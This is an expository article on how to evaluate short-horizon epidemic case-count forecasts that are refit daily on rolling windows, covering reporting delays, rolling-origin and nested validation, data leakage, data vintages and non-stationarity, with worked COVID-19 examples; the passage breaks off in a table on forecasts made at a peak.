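# Evaluating short-horizon forecasts of epidemic case counts when models are refit daily on a rolling window

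## Case counts, forecast origins and horizons

A short-horizon epidemic forecast predicts how many cases of a disease a health authority will count on a given day in the next week or two. Many forecasters fit a curve or other statistical model to the most recent daily counts, without using a theory of how the disease spreads. They extend the model forward, then repeat the process the next day when a new count arrives. The method is old, but the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual amount of data to try it on because many countries published daily counts.

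Health agencies and hospitals are the main users of these forecasts. According to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, forecasts of new cases guided the timing of restrictions and the allocation of medical resources during the pandemic. Forecasts of hospital admissions helped hospitals decide when to buy supplies, postpone elective operations and bring in extra staff. Teams that submit to the agency's COVID-19 Forecast Hub now predict weekly hospital admissions and, since June 2025, the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19, for the current week and the next three. Daily case counts are somewhat less important there now, but most of the problems of forecasting them also apply to any count reported in instalments.

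### From an infection to a number

Someone who caught the coronavirus in New York City in the late summer of 2020 took days to appear in the city's case count, if they appeared at all. Symptoms of the original strain took about five days to develop. The person then had to seek a test, a laboratory had to process it, and the health department had to add the result to its count. In *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, Harris (2022) estimated that the delay from test to published count averaged 3.3 days. Only 4% of confirmed cases appeared on the day of the test, and 87% appeared within five days.

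In *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) took 10 to 13 days as the typical time from exposure to confirmed case. With a lag that long, most of the cases that appear over the next week will come from infections that have already happened. This is one reason plain extrapolation can work at short horizons, and why a restriction that starts today should barely affect the count for some days.

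Case counts missed most infections. People without symptoms often did not seek a test, and some places had few tests. Barber and colleagues combined antibody surveys with reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and estimated that authorities had detected 6.9% of infections worldwide up to mid-November 2021, and 44.6% in high-income countries.

The share of infections detected also changes over time. Ontario changed its testing criteria during the first wave, so *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* makes separate estimates for three periods before late May 2020, when anyone with symptoms could get a test. When a daily count doubles, the count alone does not show whether infections doubled or laboratories found twice as large a share of them.

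An authority must also decide which day a case belongs to. *Impact of the Euro 2020 championship on the spread of COVID-19* reports that England, Scotland and France dated a case by when the patient gave the sample, the Netherlands by when symptoms began, and other places by when the authorities received the data. The study assumed a typical lag from infection of four days under the first two conventions and seven days under the third.

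When cases are dated by report, old figures rarely need changing, but a laboratory that sends its results in batches can create a false surge. Dating cases by test follows the disease more closely but leaves the latest days incomplete. New York's file showed 9 cases for 21 July 2020 on that day, 65 a day later and 132 the day after that. On 26 September, in the middle of a surge, it showed 456 cases for 21 September but only 11 for 26 September.

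Harris corrected for the gap by dividing each recent count by the share of cases already reported, which he estimated from past delays. For 21 September, dividing 456 by 0.870 gave 524 cases; the city's eventual count was 513. The correction works only while delays stay stable, and they had lengthened and then shortened earlier that year. Other surveillance systems are much slower. In Thailand in 2014, dengue reports passed from hospitals through district and provincial offices to the national centre, and *Challenges in Real-Time Prediction of Infectious Disease* found delays of between 1 and 50 weeks. The paper's forecasting models left out about the last three months of data.

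Every count has two dates, the day it describes and the day someone looked it up. The version of the data available on a given day is that day's *data vintage*.

### Counts, growth and the logarithmic scale

An *incident count* is the number of new cases in a period, usually a day or a week. A *cumulative count* is the total number of cases reported up to a date. The two contain the same information, since each daily count is the difference between successive totals, but the same forecast can have a much smaller percentage error when it is scored on the cumulative count. Suppose a country has reported 26,000 cases and adds 500 the next day. A forecast of 600 new cases is off by 20% on the incident count and by 0.4% on the cumulative count.

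From here on, $y_n$ is the case count on day $n$, incident unless the text says cumulative. Models are fit to a window of $w$ past days and forecast $h$ days ahead. A hat marks a forecast, so $\hat{y}_{n+h}$ is the forecast, made on day $n$, of the count $h$ days later.

Epidemics tend to grow or shrink by a factor each day rather than by a fixed number of cases. If each infected person infects others at a steady rate, a rise from 200 to 210 daily cases reflects the same process as a rise from 2,000 to 2,100. The natural logarithm of the count is convenient to work with because equal factors cover equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth is a straight line. The slope of the line is the *growth rate* $r$, which Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, define as the rate of change of the logarithm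 of incidence. A growth rate of 0.05 per day means roughly 5% more cases each day and a doubling time of $\ln 2 / r$, or about 14 days. A negative rate means decline. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts commonly add a small constant, such as 1, to the count on days without cases.

Taking logs also makes it easier to see how under-reporting affects a growth estimate. If we ignore delays, the log of the count is the log of infections plus the log of the detected share. A constant share shifts the line down without changing its slope. But if the share rises by 3% a day because testing is expanding, it adds about 0.03 to the apparent growth rate, which is a lot when the true rate is 0.05.

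Public discussion of epidemics has relied more on the *effective reproduction number*, $R_t$. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) define it in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* as the expected number of new infections that one infectious person causes in a population where some people may no longer be susceptible. The estimator they recommend for current use divides today's new infections by the sum of earlier ones, each weighted by how likely an infection of that age is to be passed on now.

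*Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls $R$ the strength of an epidemic and $r$ its speed. $R$ is above 1 exactly when $r$ is above 0. Converting between them requires the *generation interval*, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. If that interval were always $T$ days, then $R = e^{rT}$. A growth rate $r$ of 0.05 per day would mean an $R$ of 1.28 with a five-day interval and 1.65 with a ten-day one.

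Predicting the count on a particular date requires knowing how fast cases are rising or falling, which $R$ alone does not determine. The growth rate $r$ measures this directly, and estimating it does not require the generation interval. Parag and colleagues show that this second advantage is smaller than it seems. Daily counts are noisy and must be smoothed before $r$ is estimated, and the choice of smoothing can amount to the same kind of assumption as the choice of generation interval. In the models discussed here, window length is one such smoothing choice.

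### One forecast, step by step

Take a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the last 14 daily counts and extended 7 days. The day on which the forecaster does this is the *forecast origin*. It is also the last day whose data the forecast may use. The 14 days up to and including the origin are the *training window*, so $w = 14$, and the *horizon* is $h = 7$. Numbering days from the origin, so that the origin is day 0 and the first day of the window is day −13, the model is

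$$\ln y_k \approx a + b\,k, \qquad k = -13, \dots, 0.$$

Least squares picks the values of $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data. These are the model's *parameters*. The first, $a$, is the fitted level today on the log scale, and $b$ is the estimated growth rate. The one-week forecast is $e^{a + 7b}$. If the fitted level is 200 cases and $b$ is 0.05, the same line forecasts 284 cases in one week and 403 in two.

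Now suppose growth over the period turns out to be 0.07. The counts are then 326 and 533, and the forecasts fall short by 13% and 24%. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, give the general rule that, for a forecast that starts from the right level, the error on the log scale equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the horizon. A growth error that has little effect at one day can therefore cause a large forecast error at fourteen days.

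An incomplete count on the last day can greatly lower the forecast from the same line. With 14 points and a 7-day horizon, least squares gives the last point a weight of 0.46 in the forecast, on the log scale. For New York on 26 September, the file has 11 cases, while Harris's corrected estimate was 269. Replacing 269 with 11, and changing nothing else, would cut the 7-day forecast to less than a quarter of its value.

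A *hyperparameter* is a choice the forecaster makes before fitting. Here, the window length is a hyperparameter, and so is the choice of a straight line over a quadratic or cubic curve. More elaborate models have others, such as the strength of *regularization*, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. Least squares alone cannot choose the window length, because the squared gaps for 7 days and for 28 days come from different data. Forecasters usually try several settings on past days whose outcomes are known and keep the one that predicted best.

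A forecaster can judge whether a complex model is worth the effort by comparing it with a *baseline*, a simple forecast that the model should beat. The simplest is the *last-value baseline*, which repeats the latest count at every horizon, so $\hat{y}_{n+h} = y_n$.

### New data, new parameters, new settings

When a new count arrives the next morning, "updating the model" can mean several things. Once its slope and intercept are frozen, a line fitted to day numbers takes no counts as input, so the new count has no effect on its forecasts. The forecaster can instead keep the old slope but start from the newest count. If that count is 230, the 7-day forecast becomes 230 × $e^{0.35}$, or 326. The table compares this with the more thorough updates.

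| Action | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feed in new data | The starting level, now the newest count | The slope of 0.05, the 14-day window, the straight line |
| Refit | The level and slope, estimated again from the newest 14 days | The 14-day window, the straight line |
| Reselect | The window length or type of curve, if another now does better on recent days; then the level and slope | The list of settings to choose from |

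The window in the second row is *rolling*, so it drops its oldest day when it adds a new one. An *expanding* window would keep every earlier day.

Hyndsight's *Variations on rolling forecasts*, a blog post with R code, covers the same sequence for ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own recent values and errors. The first version estimates the model once and applies it unchanged to later data. The second keeps the model's order (how many past values and errors it uses) but re-estimates the coefficients before each forecast. The third also chooses the order again each time. The code for the second and third differs by one line, which may be part of why people confuse them.

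Tashman (2000) distinguishes "updating" from "recalibration" of coefficients, while other writers use "updating" for all such changes. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) points out that routine refreshes of forecasting systems combine estimating parameters with selecting the model's form, although either can be done without the other. A test that compares a model left alone for a month with one both refitted and reselected every day therefore cannot show which of the two operations helped.

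Published results on reselection seem to conflict. *Predictive Analysis of COVID-19 Time-series Data from Johns Hopkins University* (Javid, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a small study from KTH in Stockholm, concluded that choosing hyperparameters again every day was essential for stable predictions. *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models* (Spiliotis and Petropoulos, 2024) found, on large sets of monthly and daily series, that re-estimating some parameters without necessarily choosing the model's form again could be at least as accurate and required much less computation. Both findings may be right, because the second study did not use epidemic series and a model's form is not quite the same as a window length.

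Choosing between them requires a test in which each forecast uses only the data available when it was made, and some understanding of how to interpret the result when growth and reporting both keep changing. It also raises narrower questions. How many past days should a model learn from? Does daily reselection improve accuracy, or does it mostly make successive forecasts less stable? Do the more complex models beat a polynomial, or even a forecast that repeats yesterday's count? How large must a difference in error be, over a few weeks in a dozen countries, to be credible?

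## How a rolling-origin evaluation works

A researcher can test how well a forecasting routine would have worked by going back to a past day, hiding everything that came later, making the forecast and comparing it with what happened. A *rolling-origin evaluation* repeats this from many successive days, called origins. Each forecast uses only data up to its own origin, so the errors should be close to those the routine would have made live.

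### The procedure

Take a straight line fitted to log counts, and suppose the forecaster chooses its window length again every day from 7, 14 or 28 days. The evaluation then goes as follows:

1. Cut the data at origin $n$ and hide all later days.
2. Mark the last 14 visible days as the validation stretch.
3. For each window length, forecast the validation days from earlier origins and average the errors.
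4. Keep the window length with the smallest average error.
5. Refit the line with that window length on the newest data, up to and including day $n$.
6. Forecast days $n+1$ to $n+14$.
7. Uncover those days and store the error at each horizon.
8. Move the origin to day $n+1$ and start again.

Step 3 is a small rolling-origin evaluation inside the larger one, a design called *nested validation*. The routine uses the inner errors to choose the window length. The outer errors, from step 7, measure how well the routine works, including how it chooses the window length.

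The inner forecasts must use the same horizon as the outer ones. At origin 100, the validation period is days 87 to 100. A 14-day forecast of day 87 has to start from day 73, and with a 28-day window it needs data back to day 46. By the same arithmetic, the evaluation cannot begin before day 55, which is a drawback early in an epidemic. Step 5 is easy to forget, but skipping it leaves the forecaster with a line that was not fitted to the newest days.

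To compare reselecting with only refitting, a researcher can run the procedure twice, performing steps 2 to 4 at every origin in one run and only at the first origin in the other. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in error comes from reselection.

The researcher averages the errors separately for each horizon, because a 14-day forecast is much harder than a one-day forecast. With 200 days of data, origins from day 55 to day 186 give 132 errors at every horizon, but neighbouring forecasts overlap so much that these errors provide far less information than 132 independent tests would. The origin can also move more than one day at a time. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) lists the step size as one of the choices that define such a test, along with the size of the test set, the horizon and whether the window is fixed or expanding. A one-day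 step produces several forecasts for the same day, which researchers need to measure forecast stability.

In *Evaluating short-term forecasting of COVID-19 cases among different epidemiological models*, Li, Bedi and colleagues (2021) ran a rolling-origin evaluation on the 20 countries with the most confirmed cases by 22 August 2020. They started each country on the day its total reached 100 cases, gave the models 7 days of data at first, and scored forecasts over three days. Six growth curves, a standard epidemic model and an ARIMA model all did badly early on and improved as data accumulated. No model was best everywhere. The improvement is hard to interpret because they define percentage error on cumulative counts, where it tends to shrink as the total grows.

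### One split, or shuffled folds

The simplest alternative is a single split, in which the researcher fits the model once to the first part of the series and tests it on the rest. If the test consists of one forecast from the cut, the result depends heavily on where the cut falls. A cut just before a peak favours models that flatten out early, while a cut two weeks earlier favours models that extrapolate growth. Tashman complained in 2000 that researchers had never formally analysed such choices, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare, and he recommended testing over several periods. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses a full year of test data so that fluctuations within the year do not determine the result. An equivalent test for an epidemic would cover at least one rise, peak and decline.

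Recent work on air pollution suggests that the evaluation protocol can change which model wins. In one case study, *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), the machine-learning method XGBoost beat a last-value baseline at every horizon under a single split. Under rolling-origin evaluation, SARIMA, a seasonal version of ARIMA, beat XGBoost at every horizon. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, then compared the same three kinds of model at 425 European and 365 US monitoring stations, forecasting 1 to 7 days ahead. Switching protocol changed the winner at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the US ones. With nine candidate models instead of three, the European figure rose to 60.2%.

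Monahan and da Silva's two protocols scored forecasts from the same origins, at the start of each month over two years, but one fitted the models once and the other refitted them monthly. The study therefore mainly shows that refitting affects rankings. At the median European station, the model fitted once was also fitted without data from the last 637 days before the test, although a further check did not support this gap as the main cause of the ranking changes. The rankings changed most where the models were nearly tied, and a standard test found a significant difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations.

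The same study has more direct evidence that the choice of test days affects rankings. Monahan and da Silva measured how far a ranking moved on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). Shifting the refit dates by 15 days moved rankings by 0.230 on average when the test days stayed the same. In an earlier version, the shift also changed the test days, and the figure was 0.721, nearly as large as the 0.801 from switching protocol. Two models should therefore be tested on the same origins and targets, or the comparison will partly measure differences between their test days.

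*K-fold cross-validation* is the usual way to test models in other fields. It shuffles the observations, divides them into $k$ groups, and tests a model on each group after fitting it to the others. With a daily epidemic curve, this can mean fitting a model to days 49 and 51 and testing it on day 50, which is much easier than forecasting day 50 from earlier days alone.

Shuffling is sometimes valid, however. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* that k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, if the models' errors are uncorrelated. The error on one day then does not help predict the error on another, so training on later days gives the model no unfair advantage. In epidemic forecasts, errors are likely to be correlated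 when accuracy matters most. If growth slows, for example, a model that has not caught up will overshoot for several days in a row.

Earlier experiments in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012) also found that cross-validation estimated errors more accurately than a single split, but on stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. The paper suggested a blocked version, which keeps neighbouring observations together instead of shuffling them.

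In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) tested 11 ways of estimating a model's error on 62 real time series. They made the estimates from the first 70% of each series and compared them with the model's actual error on the last 30%. Ordinary cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary ones. The best methods on the non-stationary series were a single split and a repeated split at ten random points. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that kept time order tended to overestimate it.

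The day-by-day tests in that study, which most resemble the procedure above, were not the best estimators either. This matters less for daily refitting, because Cerqueira and colleagues wanted to predict the future error of one model trained on all the data so far, and a day-by-day test mixes in errors from early models trained on little data. A forecaster who refits every day wants the average performance of the routine, which includes those early errors. The series in the study were also much longer than most epidemics, with a few thousand observations each, and the forecasts went only one step ahead.

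According to *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026), most forecasting researchers still hold that a credible evaluation needs test data more recent than the training data.

### Forecasting several days ahead

Time order also limits which data a model can learn from at each origin, and the limit depends on whether the forecast is recursive or direct. A *recursive* forecast uses one model that predicts a single day ahead. The forecaster feeds each prediction back in as if it were data to predict the next day, and reaches two weeks ahead after 14 predictions. Li and colleagues forecast this way, generating each day's count from the previous day's total. A *direct* forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, so the 14-day model predicts the count in two weeks from today's data.

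A direct model learns from past pairs of inputs and outcomes. If the inputs are the last $p$ counts up to day $k$, each training pair has the form

$$(y_{k-p+1}, \dots, y_k) \;\to\; y_{k+h}.$$

At origin $n$, a model can train only on examples whose outcomes are already known. An example with inputs from day $k$ has its outcome on day $k + h$, so $k \le n - h$. A 14-day model therefore trains on inputs that are at least two weeks old. It still uses the newest counts to make its forecast, but it applies a relationship learned from older ones.

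The limit also leaves few training pairs at longer horizons. A window of $w$ days holds $w - p - h + 1$ pairs for a model that uses $p$ past counts to forecast $h$ days ahead. With a 28-day window and seven past counts, a model forecasting one day ahead has 21 pairs, and a model forecasting 14 days ahead has 8. A linear model with seven inputs and an intercept has eight coefficients, so at 14 days ahead it can normally fit its training data perfectly, including the noise.

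Suppose cases grew by 0.05 a day on the log scale until they peaked on day 93, and have fallen by 0.05 a day since. On day 100, a forecaster predicts cases 14 days ahead using data from day 79 onwards. A very simple direct model multiplies the latest count by the average 14-day growth in the window. Its eight examples start on days 79 to 86 and have an average log growth of 0.35, so it forecasts a 42% rise. A recursive model that uses the average one-day growth over the same window forecasts a 26% rise. If the decline continues, cases will halve. The recursive model would have forecast this correctly if its window had covered only the last seven daily changes, but the direct model can't use a window that short because it contains no 14-day examples.

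In a recursive forecast, a small error in daily growth adds up over 14 days, as it does for the straight line on the log scale. The one-day model is also fitted to predict only one day ahead, and in case data that may depend more on weekday reporting than on the course of the epidemic. A direct model avoids both problems and may well be the better choice when the series is long and fairly stable. The straight line is fitted once to every day up to the origin, and that fit gives the forecasts for all horizons, so it is neither recursive nor direct.

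Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, faced the same limit in a different task, predicting how much health authorities would later correct a published figure. They could train only on dates whose corrected figures were already available. They waited 14 days for confirmed cases in Massachusetts and 60 days for US insurance claims. Their forecasts were stable for most of the test period but got worse during the Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22. They attribute this to the delay, because coefficients estimated from older data could not follow an abrupt change in reporting.

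### How later information gets in

Information from the future can enter the forecasts even when training and test days are strictly separate. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it usually makes a model look better than it would have been in use.

The most common form of leakage is probably tuning on the test days. A researcher tries ten window lengths, evaluates each on the test days, and reports the best score. That score is partly luck, and nobody forecasting at the time could have known which length would score best. Nested validation solves this because each choice uses only outcomes known at the origin. The inner validation can be less strict about time order without using any test outcomes. Tang and colleagues chose most of their settings by three-fold cross-validation within the training data, so some folds test on earlier dates than they train on. This may lead to poor settings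 but does not contaminate the final scores.

Smoothing can also leak future data into a forecast, though less obviously. Many analysts replace daily counts with a seven-day average to remove the weekday pattern. If the average is centred, the value for day $n$ includes the counts for days $n+1$ to $n+3$, so the input to a one-day forecast already contains the count being predicted. A trailing average, over day $n$ and the six days before it, uses no future counts but lags behind the current level. When cases grow at a rate of 0.05 a day, it is about 13% too low. If the researcher also scores the forecast against a trailing average, six of the seven counts in tomorrow's value are already known, so one-day forecasts will look very accurate.

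Scaling can also leak future data into a model's inputs. Neural networks often work better when the data lie between 0 and 1, so a programmer may divide the whole series by its maximum before cutting it at the origin. During the rise of a wave, a scaled value of 0.2 then means that the peak will be five times as high as today's count. Recomputing the scale at every origin, using only the data available by then, prevents this. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), a study of COVID-19 in Ontario, uses only data from before each 12-week validation block for preprocessing, constructing predictors and choosing settings.

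None of these precautions helps if the data file includes revisions made after the forecast origin. A researcher who downloads a case series a year later gets corrected counts for every day, including the days just before each origin, which were badly incomplete at the time. For confirmed cases in Massachusetts, Tang and colleagues compared the seven-day average published one day after a given date with the figure for the same date published 14 days after it. The later figure was typically about 13 times the early one, a gap of 2.56 on the log scale. They report this as an error of 1,189% relative to the early figure, which means the early figure was about 92% below the later one. Their correction model cut the error to about 13%.

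Over 90% of these cases were reported within a week. Insurance claims for COVID-19 were much slower. Their typical error was still about 20% after two weeks, and in most states the figures for 1 August 2021 took more than 180 days to settle. The share of antigen tests that were positive was off by about 14% when first published. A ratio can therefore be less distorted than a count, because the delays affect both its numerator and its denominator.

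A fair test therefore needs two versions of the data. The researcher should fit the model to the version available on the day of the forecast and score the forecast against a later version, ideally one with a fixed delay such as 60 days. Monahan and da Silva used a frozen archive so that others could repeat their work exactly, which is good practice, but an archive of corrected values does not contain the data a forecaster would have had at the time.

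### A year of forecasts for six US states

For example, in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) forecast daily cases two weeks ahead in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York from 15 March 2020 to 15 March 2021. Before each forecast, they refit every model on roughly the last two months of data.

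It is less clear how often they did this. In the introduction, they describe fitting the models for each day, but in the methods section they say they made forecasts on Sundays over 51 weeks. The second description is more specific and matches how they scored the results. It implies 306 forecasts per model at each horizon, whereas daily origins would have given over 2,000.

They compared five models. EpiEstim and EpiNow2 estimate the reproduction number and project new infections from earlier ones. The other three, SARIMA, Prophet and a Gaussian process, are statistical models that don't represent disease transmission. Prophet combines a trend whose slope can change with a weekly pattern. The Gaussian process assumes that counts close together in time are similar and estimates how quickly the similarity fades. Each model produces a range of possible outcomes with probabilities.

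Banholzer and colleagues summed the daily forecasts into weekly totals because EpiEstim does not account for weekdays. Their main score was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), computed on the log scale. It extends the absolute error to probability forecasts, and lower scores are better.

The Gaussian process had the lowest (best) average score at both one and two weeks, and the best score in each of the six states. Prophet did worst, and the other three models had similar scores in between. At two weeks, the Gaussian process's lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was not statistically significant. Its advantage was clearest during declines, because it picked up the peak and the following decline sooner. In Arizona, most of the models overshot the January 2021 peak at two weeks and missed the decline that followed.

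The ranking changed when the task was to predict weeks in which cases would rise by more than 25%, and Prophet was the most accurate of the five models. The ranges from Prophet, SARIMA and EpiEstim were too narrow, so the true count fell outside them too often, while those from EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process were somewhat too wide. Banholzer and colleagues conclude that statistical models are at least as accurate overall as those with epidemiological knowledge built in. This seems fair for the Gaussian process and SARIMA, but less so for Prophet on the main score.

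Two of the leaks above apply here. The authors used the data as they stood on 1 January 2022, more than nine months after the last forecast, so the models were never tested on incomplete recent counts, which the authors acknowledge. They also tried several variants of each model and compared only those that had scored best over the same test year. This probably did little harm, since they found that the choice of variant made only a marginal difference. Prophet's best setting was the most flexible one they tried, so an even more flexible trend might have done better.

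The study shows that simple statistical models refit daily on a short rolling window can perform about as well as more elaborate ones. Window length and model settings stayed fixed all year, so the study cannot show whether two months is the right window or whether reselecting the settings helps. It also has no last-value baseline, so it does not show whether any of the five models forecast better than repeating the latest count.

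### What a published evaluation has to state

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 forecasting models on 40 collections of epidemic data, 21 of them on COVID-19. It describes its test as a "fixed-origin evaluation protocol" and, a little later, as a "rolling-window evaluation scheme". Its error formulas cover only one stretch of $h$ days after the end of the training data. The most likely reading is that each model forecasts once per horizon, and that "rolling" refers to the windows of 24 observations that slide through the training data.

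On that reading, the seven-day test for Belgium uses one week out of 1,312 days. Panja and colleagues found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two large models pretrained on many other time series, did best overall, and consistent results over 40 collections are some evidence for that ranking. But a single origin per collection cannot show how a model behaves through a rise, a peak and a decline. Pretraining also introduces a possible source of leakage that older models did not have. TimesFM learned partly from real series, and any that covered the test period could have leaked information about it.

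EpiCastBench uses a mixed method for multi-day forecasts. Its models learn to predict blocks of 12 observations at once, so the 14-day and 30-day forecasts need more than one block, and the later blocks presumably use earlier predictions as inputs. The table compares this design with the two COVID-19 studies.

| | Li and colleagues | Banholzer and colleagues | Panja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
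| Origins | Successive, starting after 7 days of data | 51 Sundays (methods) or every day (introduction) | Apparently one per series and horizon |
| Training data | Grows as the origin advances | About the last 56 days | The series before the test stretch |
| Horizon for daily data | 3 days | 14 days, scored as two weekly totals | 7, 14 and 30 days |
| Choice of settings | Same models throughout | Best variant on the test year | Library defaults, no tuning |

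Anyone who wants to repeat an evaluation needs the first and last origin, the step between them, and the length and type of the training window. They also need the dates on which the researcher refitted and reselected the model, the outcomes that guided the selection, and whether the forecasts were direct or recursive. They need the data vintage given to the model, the version used for scoring, and any smoothing or scaling. Refit dates are worth reporting because shifting them by 15 days changed the winner at 4.9% of Monahan and da Silva's European stations.

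A small table can show much of this. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) has one with a row for each origin. At the second origin, for example, the model trains on days 1 to 422, calibrates on days 423 to 527 and forecasts days 528 to 537. But the text calls the results "one-day-ahead forecasts" while numbering their horizons from 1 to 10, so a reader cannot tell whether the forecast for day 537 used data up to day 527 or day 536. This could make a large difference to the error.

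## Why epidemic series are non-stationary, and what that does to test results

A rolling-origin evaluation is a guide to future accuracy only if the series keeps behaving in roughly the same way, which epidemic series rarely do for long.

### What has to stay constant

A series is *strictly stationary* if its probabilities do not depend on the date. For any set of days, the counts then have the same joint distribution as the counts on the same set of days shifted by a week or a year. Much of forecasting theory needs only a weaker condition, *covariance stationarity*:

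$$E[y_n] = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_n) = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_n, y_{n+k}) = \gamma_k \qquad \text{for every day } n.$$

In a stationary series, the mean and variance are the same every day, and the covariance between two days depends only on the number of days $k$ between them. The series can still swing widely and have long runs of high or low values. But the process behind it does not change, so a long enough test normally gives a good estimate of a method's future error.

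### Trends and changing growth

A steady trend is the easiest form of non-stationarity to handle. The cumulative count has no constant mean because it rises for as long as people fall ill. *Differencing*, which replaces each value with its change from the day before, turns it into the daily count. During exponential growth the daily count has a trend too, but differencing its logarithm leaves the growth rate, which is constant apart from noise. In *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021) estimated trends from daily changes in the log of the cumulative count, for forecasts that they published about four times a week, eventually for some 50 countries.

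Differencing once is enough only while the growth rate stays constant. Restrictions, new variants and vaccination all change it, and *A dynamic ensemble model for short-term forecasting in pandemic situations* lists them among the strong violations of stationarity in COVID-19 data. A local event can also change the growth rate. Doornik and colleagues show that Germany's estimated reproduction number rose in mid-June 2020 because of infections at a meat plant in Gütersloh.

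Differencing the log counts a second time gives the daily change in the growth rate. If growth drops overnight from 0.05 to −0.05, this series is zero on every day but one, when it is −0.1. That day can't be predicted from the earlier counts. Differencing also amplifies noise. If each log count has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the first differences has variance $2\sigma^2$ and the noise in the second differences has variance $6\sigma^2$.

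The last-value baseline suits a series whose log counts change by zero on average, while extending the recent trend suits one whose growth rate changes by zero on average. Either pattern can describe an epidemic reasonably well for a few weeks.

### Noise and measurement

The noise in case counts grows with the counts. Bosse and colleagues measured how the error score of the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast rose with the number of cases it predicted. For forecasts one and two weeks ahead, the score was proportional to the predicted number raised to the power 0.88, so doubling the predicted number raised the typical error by about 84%. Pure counting noise would typically give a power of 0.5, and a constant percentage error would give a power of 1. Some of the error comes from wrong forecasts of growth, so the power does not measure noise alone.

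Taking logs makes the errors at high and low counts roughly comparable. Forecasts that kept rising after a peak contributed a lot to the total error on the original scale but less on the log scale, where forecasts that missed the start of a rise mattered more. The ranking of the models changed as a result.

Changes in measurement are the most varied source of non-stationarity. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* found a 7.0-day cycle in both US cases and deaths. *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series* found that UK deaths followed a strong weekly cycle by date of report but not by date of death, so the cycle came from office routines rather than the disease. The same is probably true of most weekly cycles in cases.

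A fixed weekly pattern is easy to remove, for example by comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier, but the patterns change. Doornik and colleagues found no weekly pattern in EU case totals in March and April 2020, a regular one in May and June, and a more complex one from July that changed again in the autumn. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* reports that a single curve fitted Germany's weekly pattern until 22 December 2020, just before the Christmas holidays, when the swings grew larger. Restrictions may also affect the pattern. In one Massachusetts county, *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found 2.45 to 2.88 times as many reported tests on weekdays as on Sundays during a strict phase, and 1.72 to 2.24 times as many during a looser one.

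If a model ignores the weekly pattern, its forecasts can be biased in a way that depends on the weekday they start from. Until November 2020, the Los Alamos National Laboratory did not adjust its forecasts for the day of the week. Doornik and colleagues show that its forecasts of deaths in Brazil were consistently too low when they started from a Monday, the low point of the week, and too high when they started from a Thursday. A test with only Monday origins would show a large bias that a test with daily origins would mostly average out.

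Other measurement changes are one-off events:

- **Holidays.** The case file used by Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, shows zero cases for Florida on 27 November 2021, two days after Thanksgiving. They do not give the cause.
- **Lost and late reports.** An obsolete spreadsheet format left almost 16,000 UK cases out of the count between 25 September and 2 October 2020, and officials added them on 3 and 4 October. Growth seemed to slow and then leap, just as the second wave was getting established.
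- **Corrections.** Chile revised its total upwards in June 2020 but did not at first spread the extra cases over earlier days, so forecasts briefly pointed to an explosion.
- **Testing rules.** A change in who can get a test, like those in Ontario, can distort apparent growth in the same way.

Researchers often delete the worst of these anomalies before scoring. Bosse and colleagues removed an average of about 13% of weekly case observations per location. This is reasonable when comparing scoring methods, but a forecaster working live cannot do it.

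### A forecast made at a peak

Of these departures, a change in the growth rate probably makes test results hardest to interpret. Suppose log cases rise by 0.05 a day up to the forecast origin, then fall by 0.05 a day. One method extends the old trend and the other repeats the last value, $y_n$. After $h$ days the true count is $y_n e^{-0.05h}$. The trend forecast is $y_n e^{0.05h}$, too high by a factor of $e^{0.1h}$, and the last-value forecast is too high by a factor of $e^{0.05h}$. The table gives the ratio of each forecast to the true count, both for this case and for continued growth.

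| Horizon | Old trend, cases turn | Last value, cases turn | Old trend, growth continues | Last value, growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 7 days | 2.01 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
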